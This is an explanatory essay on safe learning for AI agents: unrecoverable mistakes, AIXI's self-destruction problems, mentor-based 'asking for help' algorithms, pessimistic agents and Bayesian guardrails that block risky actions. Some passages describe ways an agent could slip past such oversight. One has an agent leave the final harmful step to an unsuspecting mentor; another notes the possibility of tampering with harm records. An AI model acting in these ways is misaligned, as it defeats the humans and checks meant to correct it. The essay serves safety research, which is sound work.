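Suppose a program starts with the number 0, adds 2 at every step, and prints a 0 if the number is odd and a 1 otherwise. Emmy could watch its output for a century and still not be certain that it will never print a 0. She could tell in a moment by reading the code, because the number starts even and adding 2 keeps it even.

The five-state proof relies heavily on this kind of reasoning. For many machines, the researchers found a set of situations that includes the starting point, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts. A simpler argument was enough for the roughly 95 percent of non-halting machines that settle into a loop, which a computer can detect from a record of their internal steps. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, starts repeating itself only after more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps.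 At a billion steps a second, reaching that point would take more than 10<sup>25</sup> times the age of the universe.

Now that the proof exists, anyone can tell whether a five-state machine will ever stop by watching it for 47,176,870 steps, which takes a modern computer very little time. But watching alone could not have shown that this was long enough. The researchers had to analyse the machines that were still running and prove that they would never stop.

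But Demski and Garrabrant are too optimistic when they suggest that the problem would be easy for anyone who could examine the code. A program could go through the even numbers above 2, printing a 1 for each that is the sum of two primes and a 0 for each that isn't. A programmer can understand every line, but nobody knows whether it ever prints a 0. Goldbach's conjecture, unsettled since 1742, is that it never does. A Turing machine needs only 25 states to run the Goldbach check. Another machine, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, it runs forever, but nobody can prove from them that it does.

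Reading the code can also provide strong evidence without a proof. A six-state machine called Antihydra in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers in this sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers occur like fair coin flips, the chance of halting is below 10<sup>−200,000,000</sup>, according to Blanchard and colleagues. They believe that a proof would be very hard, because the question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult problem in number theory. They also warn that a bad probabilistic model can give a 100% chance of halting to a machine that mathematicians have proved never halts.

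Emmy doesn't have to settle every case, however. She can choose her program, so she can accept only those she can prove safe. She would reject Antihydra, which is almost certainly harmless, but she would still have plenty of programs to choose from for printing 1s. For a harder task, there might be no program that does the job and that she can prove safe. Proofs of this kind are currently far out of reach for large neural networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes instead to estimate from a network's internal workings how often it will cause a catastrophe, and to train it until that estimate is acceptably small.

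## Mistakes from which the agent cannot learn

Emmy loses only time when she watches a program print digits. Trying an action is riskier, because it may lead her into a trap from which she can never recover. For example, a delivery robot that clips a kerb can take the corner more widely the next day, but one that drives off a pier can never use what it learned.

### Two doors

Suppose Emmy is in a corridor and has to go through one of two doors. Behind one she receives a reward of 1 every day forever, and behind the other she receives 0. She cannot come back out. In world A the good door is on the left, and in world B it is on the right. The worlds are otherwise identical, so she cannot tell from what she has seen which one she is in.

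Any method Emmy uses leads her to the left door with some probability q. Her chance of ruin is then 1 − q in world A and q in world B. These add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more. Tossing a coin makes both exactly ½, and no method has a lower worst-case chance of ruin. A confident prior doesn't help. If Emmy is 99 percent sure the left door is the good one, she goes left, and in world B she is certain to be ruined.

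The Bayesian bound on prediction still holds. If Emmy gives each world a probability of one half, she loses one bit when she discovers what is behind her door, and all her later predictions are perfect, even if she chose the wrong door.

Emmy's regret is the reward she loses compared with an agent that knows which world it is in. In the worse world, her expected regret after T days is at least T/2, so her average regret per day never falls below ½. If she could return to the corridor every evening, she would lose at most one day's reward, and her average regret would be at most 1/T.

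Emmy could avoid ruin if she were allowed to stay in the corridor, say for a reward of 0.4 a day. But she would learn nothing about the doors by staying there, and her regret would grow by 0.6 a day in both worlds.

### What the usual guarantees assume

Theorists have proved that many learning algorithms achieve low regret, although these algorithms essentially try every kind of behaviour and keep what works. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) explain in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most of these proofs assume the learner can recover from every mistake.

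The standard theory of online learning leaves out the lasting effects of mistakes because of how it defines regret. Regret compares the learner with the best policy on the same sequence of situations that the learner met. If a mistake on Monday makes every later day terrible, the best policy has to face the same terrible days, so the learner's regret includes only Monday's loss. The theory of reinforcement learning does count lasting effects, but it usually assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, either because no action is irreversible or because the agent starts afresh at regular intervals.

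The usual goal, that average regret per round should shrink towards zero, is also too weak for catastrophes because total regret can still keep growing. Plaut and colleagues instead want the total probability of catastrophe to approach zero.

Some algorithms can satisfy safety rules they don't know at the start, without outside help. According to Plaut and colleagues, the strongest such results assume that the agent begins with a policy it knows to be safe, observes how close it comes to breaking the rules, and is regularly reset. Engineers could provide all three in a laboratory, but a sufficiently general agent will still meet unfamiliar situations after deployment.

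Simplifying assumptions are often harmless. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives the example of an algorithm designed for noise that follows a bell curve, which often does only slightly worse with real noise. But an algorithm designed on the assumption that every mistake is recoverable can fail catastrophically, because its design doesn't account for mistakes it can't recover from.

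### Why curiosity is dangerous

Low regret may be too strict a requirement, since an agent that makes one irreversible mistake at the start keeps accumulating regret forever. Cohen and colleagues study a weaker one, asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the agent eventually do about as well as any agent could from its current position. An agent in a trap meets this requirement easily, because no agent could do better from there.

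Even asymptotic optimality is a dangerous goal. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent is guaranteed to become asymptotically optimal in every environment that a computer could simulate, then with probability 1 the agent either is destroyed or eventually loses every recognizable opportunity to bring about its own destruction. They call this loss incapacitation.

To see why, suppose the agent has jumped off a low roof three times and got only bruises. Some computable environment would have produced exactly the same history, but would give the highest possible reward forever after a fourth jump. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent must eventually jump a fourth time. The same argument applies to the fifth jump and to any other computable routine. The agent therefore has to try every such routine repeatedly, in every recognizable kind of situation that keeps recurring.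 If a routine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something wonderful.

The theorem assumes that the true environment does not offer nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that had found such rewards would have no reason to keep exploring. Cohen and colleagues say that the theorem's conclusion holds even without this assumption for every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time. One of these is Inq, described in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and the proof that it is asymptotically optimal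 requires that it not look too far ahead.

The theorem is less alarming for agents that can rule out some environments in advance, because it applies only if the guarantee covers every computable environment. It also doesn't establish how soon the destruction will come. Cohen and colleagues reason that a real-world agent that cannot destroy itself must have lost a great deal of ability, like a hospital patient who isn't allowed a pen. But an agent that had made itself extremely secure might also count as incapacitated, so incapacitation need not always be bad.

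AIXI has no such guarantee, and it can decide to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses between a safe action, which always gives a reward of ½, and an uncertain one. The agent assigns a probability of ½ to the hypothesis that the uncertain action never gives any reward. Otherwise, the action gives a reward of 1 at every step from some unknown time onwards. There is a 25 percent chance that these rewards begin at the first step, so trying the action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59, if each step counts 10 percent less than the one before.

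If the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever produce a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt would lose more reward than it could be expected to gain, so the agent never tries the action again and won't find out if it starts producing rewards at step 150. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

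### The end of the agent itself

People who survive a flood can use what they learned to prepare for the next one. Emmy can never correct her forecast of her own destruction in this way, because she won't exist afterwards to learn from it.

AIXI also faces the anvil problem. *Anvil Problem* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". To choose an action, AIXI also works out the best action at each later step, and it assumes that it will carry these out even if the anvil has crushed its computer. AIXI may be able to predict what its camera would show, but it cannot represent damage to the process that makes its choices.

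The dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* discusses whether rewards could solve this. A punishment after the anvil has landed comes too late. Hutter suggests that a person watch AIXI and lower its reward as soon as it starts to lift the anvil. This helps only with dangers that the person recognises in time.

The anvil argument is informal and doesn't prove that AIXI would destroy itself. AIXI could learn a lot about anvils and computers without having any concept of itself. *Anvil Problem* also mentions a possible repair that changes how AIXI treats past actions it would not have chosen. Engineers could harmlessly interfere with its circuits so that its arm moves left when it has chosen right. If AIXI keeps comparing its choices with the arm's movements, it can learn that physical interference leads to bad actions, and it may infer that an anvil would interfere permanently. But understanding itself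 better would not solve the general problem, since Emmy knows she has a head and still can't tell which door is safe.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, represent death in AIXI's mathematics. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them. The probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. If a hypothesis assigns 60 percent to rain and 30 percent to sunshine, 10 percent is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies before it can observe anything. They prove that AIXI then acts as if death meant a reward of 0 forever.

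This makes the agent's attitude to death depend on the range of rewards its engineers choose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death. If the engineers subtract a constant so that all rewards are negative, death becomes the best possible outcome and the agent seeks it, even though shifting all rewards by the same amount normally doesn't change an agent's choices.

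An agent's estimate of its own risk of death also tends to fall the longer it lives. Suppose Emmy starts with equal probabilities for a safe world and for one in which she has a 1 in 100 chance of dying each day, and that she is in the dangerous one. If she is still alive after 500 days, she gives the dangerous world a probability of 0.7 percent and puts her risk of dying the next day at about 1 in 15,000, although it is still 1 in 100. Only about 1 in 150 agents in her position would live that long, but all the survivors would make the same mistake.

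Emmy has applied Bayes' rule correctly, because 500 days of survival are more likely in a safe world. But only her death would count as evidence for the dangerous world, and she can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk of death from the actions it takes approaches zero, whatever the true risk is.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the missing probability represents death. They know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide, and a program that stops may just have no further predictions. They suggest treating the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next. An agent could respond to this ignorance by assuming the worst. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst case is a reward of 0 forever, which gives the same result as treating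 the missing probability as death.

In other cases, the interpretation can decide whether the agent takes a deadly risk. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50 percent chance that the interaction ends before the agent receives it. The first step's reward is multiplied by ½, the second's by ¼, and so on, so always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the end of the interaction means death, always choosing action 2 is worth only ⅔, and the agent chooses action 1. But the lowest reward in this environment is 1, so an agent that treats the gap as ignorance assumes that it will keep receiving at least 1 per step whatever happens. This raises the value of always choosing action 2 to 4/3. The agent therefore chooses action 2, and it will make no later observation that could reveal the mistake.

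Earlier in 2025, Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct way of making AIXI part of its world. Their "joint AIXI" predicts its own actions along with its observations, so it treats those actions as evidence about its world. They tested it in almost the simplest possible environment, where each observation repeats the agent's last action. If an adversary picks the actions, joint AIXI may never become reliably confident of this pattern, although the original AIXI learns it easily.

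Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves this problem for every deterministic environment. It is an open question whether rescaling also works when chance is involved. The drawback of rescaling is that it removes death from the agent's forecasts if the missing probability does represent death.

It is also unclear how much the failure matters in practice, because joint AIXI might never choose such an adversarial sequence of actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses joint AIXI to illustrate what goes wrong with this approach, not as a proposed solution. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring have gone further by modeling the agent as nothing but bits in the environment's memory, which the environment could overwrite much as an anvil could crush Emmy. But Wyeth and Hutter are not convinced that this model assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

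### Actions the agent never takes

Martin and colleagues also consider an agent at the top of a cliff, where jumping is fatal and staying put is safe. AIXI never jumps, so it never sees evidence that would distinguish a deadly cliff from a harmless one, and its belief about jumping never changes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) makes the more general point that AIXI learns to predict how much reward its own actions will bring, but generally not how much it would get from actions it never takes.

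AIXI's belief in this example is true, but a false belief that an action is deadly would last just as long, because the agent would never test it. This is why the infra-Bayesian agent avoided the better lever in a safe world. An agent that falsely believes a deadly action is safe may well discover its mistake, but only by taking the action.

An embedded agent can also have false beliefs about its options if it knows in advance what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant explain this with the five-and-ten problem. Emmy can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and she only wants money. If she is certain that she will take the $5, she assigns zero probability to taking the $10. The usual formula for what would happen if she took the $10 divides by this probability, so it gives no answer.

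An agent that relies on logical proofs can do even worse. Suppose it takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. It considers the statement "taking the $5 yields $5, and taking the $10 yields nothing". If it found a proof of this, it would take the $5. The claim about the $10 would then be true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and anything follows from a false assumption. According to Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, then one can prove the statement. So a proof exists, and an agent that searches long enough will find it and take the $5.

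Some uncertainty about her own behaviour may not help Emmy. She may believe that she always turns left unless a cosmic ray damages her circuits. She will then expect a right turn to go badly, because she imagines making it with damaged circuits. If this is her only reason for turning left, her decision does not depend on what is on the right.

### Exploring at random

A more promising remedy is epsilon-exploration. The agent usually takes the action it considers best, but with a small probability ε it takes another one at random. Emmy would then sometimes take the $10 and see that she gets $10. If she meets similar choices often enough, she can learn what each action leads to.

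This works only if she cannot foresee when she will explore. Otherwise, she could treat those occasions as a special case and go on believing that the $10 note is worthless on ordinary days. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

Even unforeseen experiments can be misleading. In another of their examples, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A theft that results from random exploration might benefit the agent, because the interviewer may be unable to predict it or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. But the interviewer would see a policy of regular stealing in the code and reject the agent. The agent therefore learns what happens when it steals unpredictably, but little about what would happen if it stole regularly.

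Random exploration is unacceptable where there may be a trap. Suppose Emmy has ten actions, one of them fatal, and she explores on 1 percent of steps by picking one of the ten at random. Her risk of death from exploring is 1 in 1,000 per step. Her cumulative risk is 63 percent over 1,000 steps and more than 99 percent over 5,000.

An agent with ten actions, one of them fatal, could explore less and less often. If it explores at step t with probability 1/t², picking uniformly at random among the ten actions, the chance that it ever picks the fatal action by exploring is only about 16 percent. But the chance that it ever tries the best action by exploring is also about 16 percent.

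If Emmy explores with probability 1/t instead, she never stops exploring and is certain to pick the fatal action eventually. She may still learn too little about rare events, as Cohen and colleagues observe. If some feature of the world is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, she can expect to explore on only about one of these steps in her whole life.

### Learning from other people's disasters

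People know that cyanide is deadly without having tried it. If Emmy had seen someone else go through the left door and heard them scream, she would not have to guess. Many of the safe exploration methods that Cohen and colleagues list rely on such knowledge. For example, an agent can copy an expert, practise driving in a simulator, or limit itself to actions that will probably let it return to its present state.

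This is a good answer to the claim that an agent can learn about danger only by trying everything. The proof about the two doors assumes that Emmy has no relevant information, and an agent in the real world usually has some. But other people's experience helps only if the danger is the same for her. For example, a bridge that has carried thousands of pedestrians may collapse under a two-tonne robot.

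For Emmy to learn about a mistake from accident records, someone must also have made it before, and someone must have survived to report it. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may never have taken some very dangerous sequences of actions simply because these are complicated and unfamiliar. Their absence from the records would not show that they are safe. A disaster that kills everyone leaves no record for Emmy or anyone else to learn from.

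Models have similar limits. An agent can crash any number of times in a simulator, but, as with simulated storms, someone must already understand the danger to simulate it. An agent that takes only reversible actions must first judge which actions are reversible, including some it may never have tried. The weather model trained without strong cyclones shows that such judgements can be badly wrong without warning.

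If an agent insists on becoming optimal in every computable environment, no amount of outside evidence can convince it not to jump off a roof. Even if it watched a thousand others jump to their deaths, there would still be a computable environment in which its own jump brought endless reward. To avoid jumping, it has to accept that it may miss that reward. How readily it accepts this depends on its prior and on whether it can ask a mentor before it jumps.

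## Asking for help and acting cautiously

Emmy does not have to guess which door is safe if she can ask a mentor, a trusted adviser who tells her what to do in her present situation. If she asks before every action, she is exactly as safe as her mentor, but the mentor has to make every decision. Theorists have therefore looked for agents that ask less and less often and still avoid disaster.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

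Plaut and colleagues propose a model that runs for T rounds. In each round the agent sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what he would do. Each action's payoff is the chance, between 0 and 1, of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of all the payoffs is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, even if the rounds are not independent, because each payoff is conditional on the earlier rounds.

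The agent never observes the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. Similarly, a driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody learns that she survived, but not whether her chance of dying was 1 in 50 or 1 in 50,000.

Regret in this model is the mentor's overall chance of survival minus the agent's. The usual goal of vanishing average regret would be weak here. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent runs a risk of 1/√T in each of T rounds. This risk shrinks as T grows, so by the usual standard the agent is learning well. But over a million rounds the risk is 1 in 1,000 per round, and the agent's chance of surviving them all is 0.999<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about e<sup>−1000</sup>, which has 434 zeros after the decimal point. The chance of survival is roughly e<sup>−√T</sup>, so it falls further as the task gets longer.

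Plaut and colleagues use the term subconstant regret for their own goal, which is a total regret that approaches zero as the task length T grows. To keep the total risk over a million rounds at 1 percent, the agent must keep its risk per round to about 1 in 100 million. The total risk can fall as the task gets longer because the agent knows T at the start and can be more careful from the first round when T is larger.

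### When questions are too rare

Plaut and colleagues first prove that if an agent asks for help in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero as T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In the worst case, the agent almost certainly fails to survive where the mentor certainly would. The result holds even if the situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and the agent knows the entire sequence in advance.

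The proof describes each situation by a number between 0 and 1 and divides this range into equal sections. Each section has one safe action and one risky one, and knowing which is which in one section doesn't help to identify them in the others. The risky action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle.

Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent can ask about at most a tenth of the sections. It can only guess in the rest, and it will be wrong in about half of them. If the risk of catastrophe from a wrong action rises from zero at the edge of a section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, it averages 1 in 40,000. The agent makes about 450,000 wrong choices, so its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

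The worst case has between 1,000 and a million sections. With fewer than 1,000, the agent could ask about every one. The proof doesn't allow the risk to change abruptly between similar situations, so with a million sections, the risk could rise only slightly within each one. An agent could then guess throughout and still survive with a probability of about 88 percent.

### What the agent has to be able to infer

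Help is useful only if an answer also tells the agent something about situations it hasn't asked about. The positive result of Plaut and colleagues depends on two assumptions about how answers generalize to those situations.

They call one of these assumptions local generalization. Using the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a fixed number. In a later paper, they give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 millimetres, a description that records only the width may violate the assumption, and a better description would have to place the two spots further apart.

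The worst case with the 10,000 sections already satisfies local generalization, so another assumption is necessary. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. For example, the agent might know that the mentor opens a floodgate when the river is above a certain level, but not know the level.

Even this simple class can be impossible to learn if an adversary chooses the situations. He can always present a river level between the highest one at which the mentor is known to keep the gate shut and the lowest one at which she is known to open it, then choose the answer that makes the agent wrong. He can repeat this forever because there is always another level in between. To prevent this, Plaut and colleagues either limit the class further, to one with a finite Littlestone dimension, so that no adversary can force mistakes forever,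 or require some randomness in the situations, so that the adversary can't choose them exactly. With randomness, the class only needs a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of yes and no answers. For the floodgate rules it is 1, because no rule opens the gate at a low level and keeps it shut at a higher one.

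### How the algorithm decides when to ask

The algorithm combines a standard learning method called Hedge with a test for unfamiliar situations. It starts with a list of policies that approximates the whole class and gives each the same weight. In each round it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
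2. Otherwise it draws a policy at random, with heavier policies more likely, and looks at the action this policy proposes.
3. It searches the cases in which the unfamiliarity test led it to ask, and finds the most similar one in which the mentor took that same action. If even this case is too different, it asks. If not, it acts.

The last step compares the current situation only with cases in which the mentor took the proposed action. Even at a familiar river level, the agent asks before opening the gate if the mentor has always kept it shut at similar levels.

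Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and the test for unfamiliarity limits the risk from each one. Over a million rounds with a floodgate that has one measurement, scaled from 0 to 1, the algorithm asks for help at random in 10 percent of rounds and treats a case as too different if it is more than 0.0001 away. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of about 1 in 10,000, for a total added risk of about 1 percent.

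Plaut and colleagues prove that when n measurements describe a situation, regret shrinks at least as fast as T<sup>−1/(2n+1)</sup> log T, and the number of questions grows no faster than T<sup>(4n+1)/(4n+2)</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors. The table gives only the powers of T, so it shows how the bounds scale and doesn't predict actual results.

| Measurements | Share of rounds with a question, 1 million rounds | Same, 1 trillion rounds | Added risk, 1 million rounds | Same, 1 trillion rounds |
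|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 37% | 14% | 14% | 2% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% | 52% | 27% |

When each situation is described by ten measurements, which is few for a robot with a camera, the guarantee is very weak even after a trillion rounds. This is because the agent has to ask for help throughout the space of situations, and the number of distinct regions grows exponentially with the number of measurements. These are worst-case bounds, and real situations may fill only a small part of the space.

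### From surviving to doing well

An agent can avoid catastrophe without achieving anything. As in standard online learning, the comparison with the mentor also does not account for the agent's own actions leading it into worse situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could earn high reward in a world with irreversible actions, without being reset, while asking for help less and less often.

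Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that it can, under similar assumptions. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned by starting in the same place and making her own choices. If the mentor would have gone through the good door and the agent goes through the bad one, the agent's regret includes all the reward it misses afterwards.

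Their proof has three steps. First, they take an algorithm for harmless mistakes that learns the right answer in every round, and make it learn the answer only in randomly chosen rounds. Second, they add the test for unfamiliar situations, which gives an agent that avoids catastrophe. Third, they keep the same algorithm but apply local generalization to the world's response, so that copying the mentor's action from a similar state leads to nearly the same next states with nearly the same probabilities. Suppose the total chance that such copying diverts the agent from the mentor's path is 1 percent over a million steps. Even if every diversion loses all later reward, the expected loss from diversions is at most 10,000 out of a possible million.

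This is why the average loss of reward approaches zero when the total risk does. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the regret and the number of questions each grow at most like T<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup>. With ten measurements (n = 10), a task would need about 10<sup>44</sup> steps before this bound limited questions to 1 percent of steps. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions.

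### Delegating while the hypotheses disagree

An agent that reasons about possible worlds can do better than its adviser. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) considers an agent with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the adviser behaves in it. The adviser must never take an action that ruins the long-term future and must take the best action with at least some small probability, but can otherwise be quite incompetent.

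The agent draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the agent goes ahead, since the adviser never takes a ruinous action. Otherwise, the agent lets the adviser act.

Suppose Emmy wants to take the left door, but one of her remaining hypotheses implies that her adviser would never do so. She lets him choose, so she can learn from him without taking the risk herself. If he goes left, she can rule out that hypothesis, and if he goes right, she has avoided what may have been a trap.

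This makes asking much rarer than in the model with continuous situations. Kosoy proves that if the agent plans about H steps ahead, the number of delegations grows roughly like H<sup>1/4</sup>, and the regret relative to the best possible policy, not just the adviser's, grows roughly like H<sup>3/4</sup>. For H = 1,000,000, these powers are about 32 and 32,000. The constants are large, though. The worst-case regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, so with 1,000 hypotheses it is uninformative until H exceeds roughly 10<sup>18</sup>, even ignoring the other factors.

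The guarantee assumes realizability for the adviser as well as for the world. It also allows a small chance of disaster, because the agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, and bad luck may make it drop the true one. Finally, it requires a finite number of states and actions. An agent could then in principle ask about every state once, but a real robot hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice.

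### The pessimistic agent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) drop the assumption that the world has finitely many states. Their agent can consider infinitely many hypotheses, as long as they can be numbered and include the true one. Starting with the most probable, it keeps hypotheses until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. An agent with β = 0.95 is "95 percent pessimistic". The agent then chooses the plan whose worst-case reward across these hypotheses is highest.

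Such an agent wouldn't explore much alone, so it has a mentor. At each step it randomly samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, and calculates the mentor's expected reward if both were true. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin. It also defers if its own worst-case reward would be zero whatever it did.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero. Their main safety result is that, for any event the agent's hypotheses can detect, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to make it happen for the first time. This holds even if nobody tells the agent what the event is or that it is bad.

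Cohen and Hutter's proof reverses the argument about jumping off the roof. It replaces the world that rewards the next jump forever with one that matches the true world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until then, this world predicts every observation as well as the true one does, so no evidence can rule it out. If the agent keeps it among its hypotheses, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks for help.

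This works only if β is high enough to keep the harsher world on the list. The probability that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the prior probability of the true world and c is how likely the harsher world is relative to the true one. If c and w are both 1 in 1,000, limiting the risk to 1 percent requires a β of 99.999999 percent. Having the mentor make all the decisions for a long initial period would help, since the agent could then begin acting on its own with a much higher probability for the true world.

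The theorem only concerns who takes the final step. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who chooses between heads and tails with a fair coin, although heads pays twice as much. The agent learns to prefer heads, so an observer trying to tell whether the coin is biased will certainly become 99 percent sure that it is at some point, however pessimistic the agent is. If only the mentor chose, this would probably never happen. The example is consistent with the theorem because the mentor can make the flip that convinces the observer. If the event were a flood, an agent could similarly bring the river close to the top of the dyke and leave an unsuspecting mentor to take the last, harmless-looking step.

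This agent could run only with very simple sets of hypotheses. Its performance guarantees hold only in the long run and don't limit how long it takes to match the mentor or how many questions it asks before then. The safety result applies from the start, but it covers good events as well as bad ones, so the agent will be equally reluctant to do good things for the first time, such as curing a disease.

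### A guardrail of cautious theories

A pessimistic agent builds caution into its plans. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes leaving the agent unchanged and checking each action before the agent takes it. A separate system estimates an upper limit on the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if this limit is too high.

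They explain the idea with a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. In a vote, the majority may overrule the member who correctly foresees the harm. Acting on the most alarming prediction would be safe, but it would rule out almost every action, because some member would predict harm. The guardrail therefore considers only theories that are plausible enough given the data, and uses the highest probability of harm among them.

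It is difficult to decide how probable a theory must be for the guardrail to consider it. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by probability and admit a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all likelier ones. Suppose Emmy is 99.9 percent sure that a bridge will hold and gives 0.1 percent to a theory under which it will certainly collapse. Averaging the theories, weighted by probability, gives a risk of 0.1 percent. With α = 0.01, the guardrail ignores the collapse theory and estimates the risk as zero, but with α = 0.00001, it admits that theory and estimates the risk as 100 percent.

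Only the smaller value of α comes with a guarantee. A true theory can look bad for a while by chance, but there is at least a 99 percent chance that its probability never falls below a hundredth of its prior. If its prior is 1 in 1,000, any α below 0.00001 is low enough that, with at least 99 percent probability, the guardrail's estimate will never be lower than the true risk of any action. This holds even if the data are not i.i.d. If they are, Bengio and colleagues prove that it is eventually enough to use a single theory, the one for which probability times predicted harm is highest, though they don't say how much data this takes.

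The guardrails were tested on a small game in which an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times and dies if a reward exceeds a limit. The agent's goal therefore conflicts with its safety. With a low α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α close to 1, the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories.

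In the test, even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths when it accepted any action with a risk of up to 10 percent. Twenty-five actions in a row, each with a 10 percent risk, would kill the agent with a probability of 93 percent, so the limit on each action has to allow for how many actions will follow. Guardrails with a high α overestimated the risk more often than the theoretical guarantee required, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. They usually underestimated the risk when an action had a 50 percent chance of causing death, so their good record across all actions again concealed errors about the most dangerous ones.

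Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open, including how to limit overcaution and how to find the relevant theories quickly enough. They also point out that as long as the records are accurate, data cannot distinguish the theory "this causes harm" from "this causes somebody to record harm". With a low α, the guardrail considers both theories, so it can at least reject the first attempt to tamper with the records.

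### Doing nothing when nobody can help

Providing a mentor for every deployed system may be impractical, and even an available mentor can respond too slowly. A car at 65 miles an hour travels about 58 metres in the two seconds a person might need to understand the question.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows a policy it already has. The policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. It works well in the most familiar situation, and its reward can change only gradually as situations become less similar to that one.

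An agent needs some caution. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always tries its policy once at the start, as standard algorithms do, can have an infinite expected loss from that one attempt. But too much caution can also make it miss rewards. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, all at a distance of 1,000 from anything familiar, and the reward may fall by 1 for each unit of distance. The agent could lose 999 by trying the policy once or miss a reward of 1,000 by never trying it, and it has no safe way to find out which.

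Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a certain distance of the familiar situation, and only where its experience has not proved that acting is harmful. If the situations come independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret per round approaches zero. The distance grows with the length of the task, so the agent risks larger losses on longer tasks. This is reasonable for large losses, but not for catastrophes in Christiano's sense.

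The assumption that doing nothing is always safe is harder to meet. A delivery robot on a pavement can usually stop safely, but a car in the fast lane can't, and leaving a floodgate where it is during a storm may flood the town.

### Does the mentor know the danger?

In every method with a mentor, the agent asks about the situations it knows least about. This is ideal for ordinary gaps in its knowledge, because an experienced driver, for example, knows about ice even if the robot doesn't. But the mentor may also be guessing about a disaster that has never happened. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor, and they suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the system.

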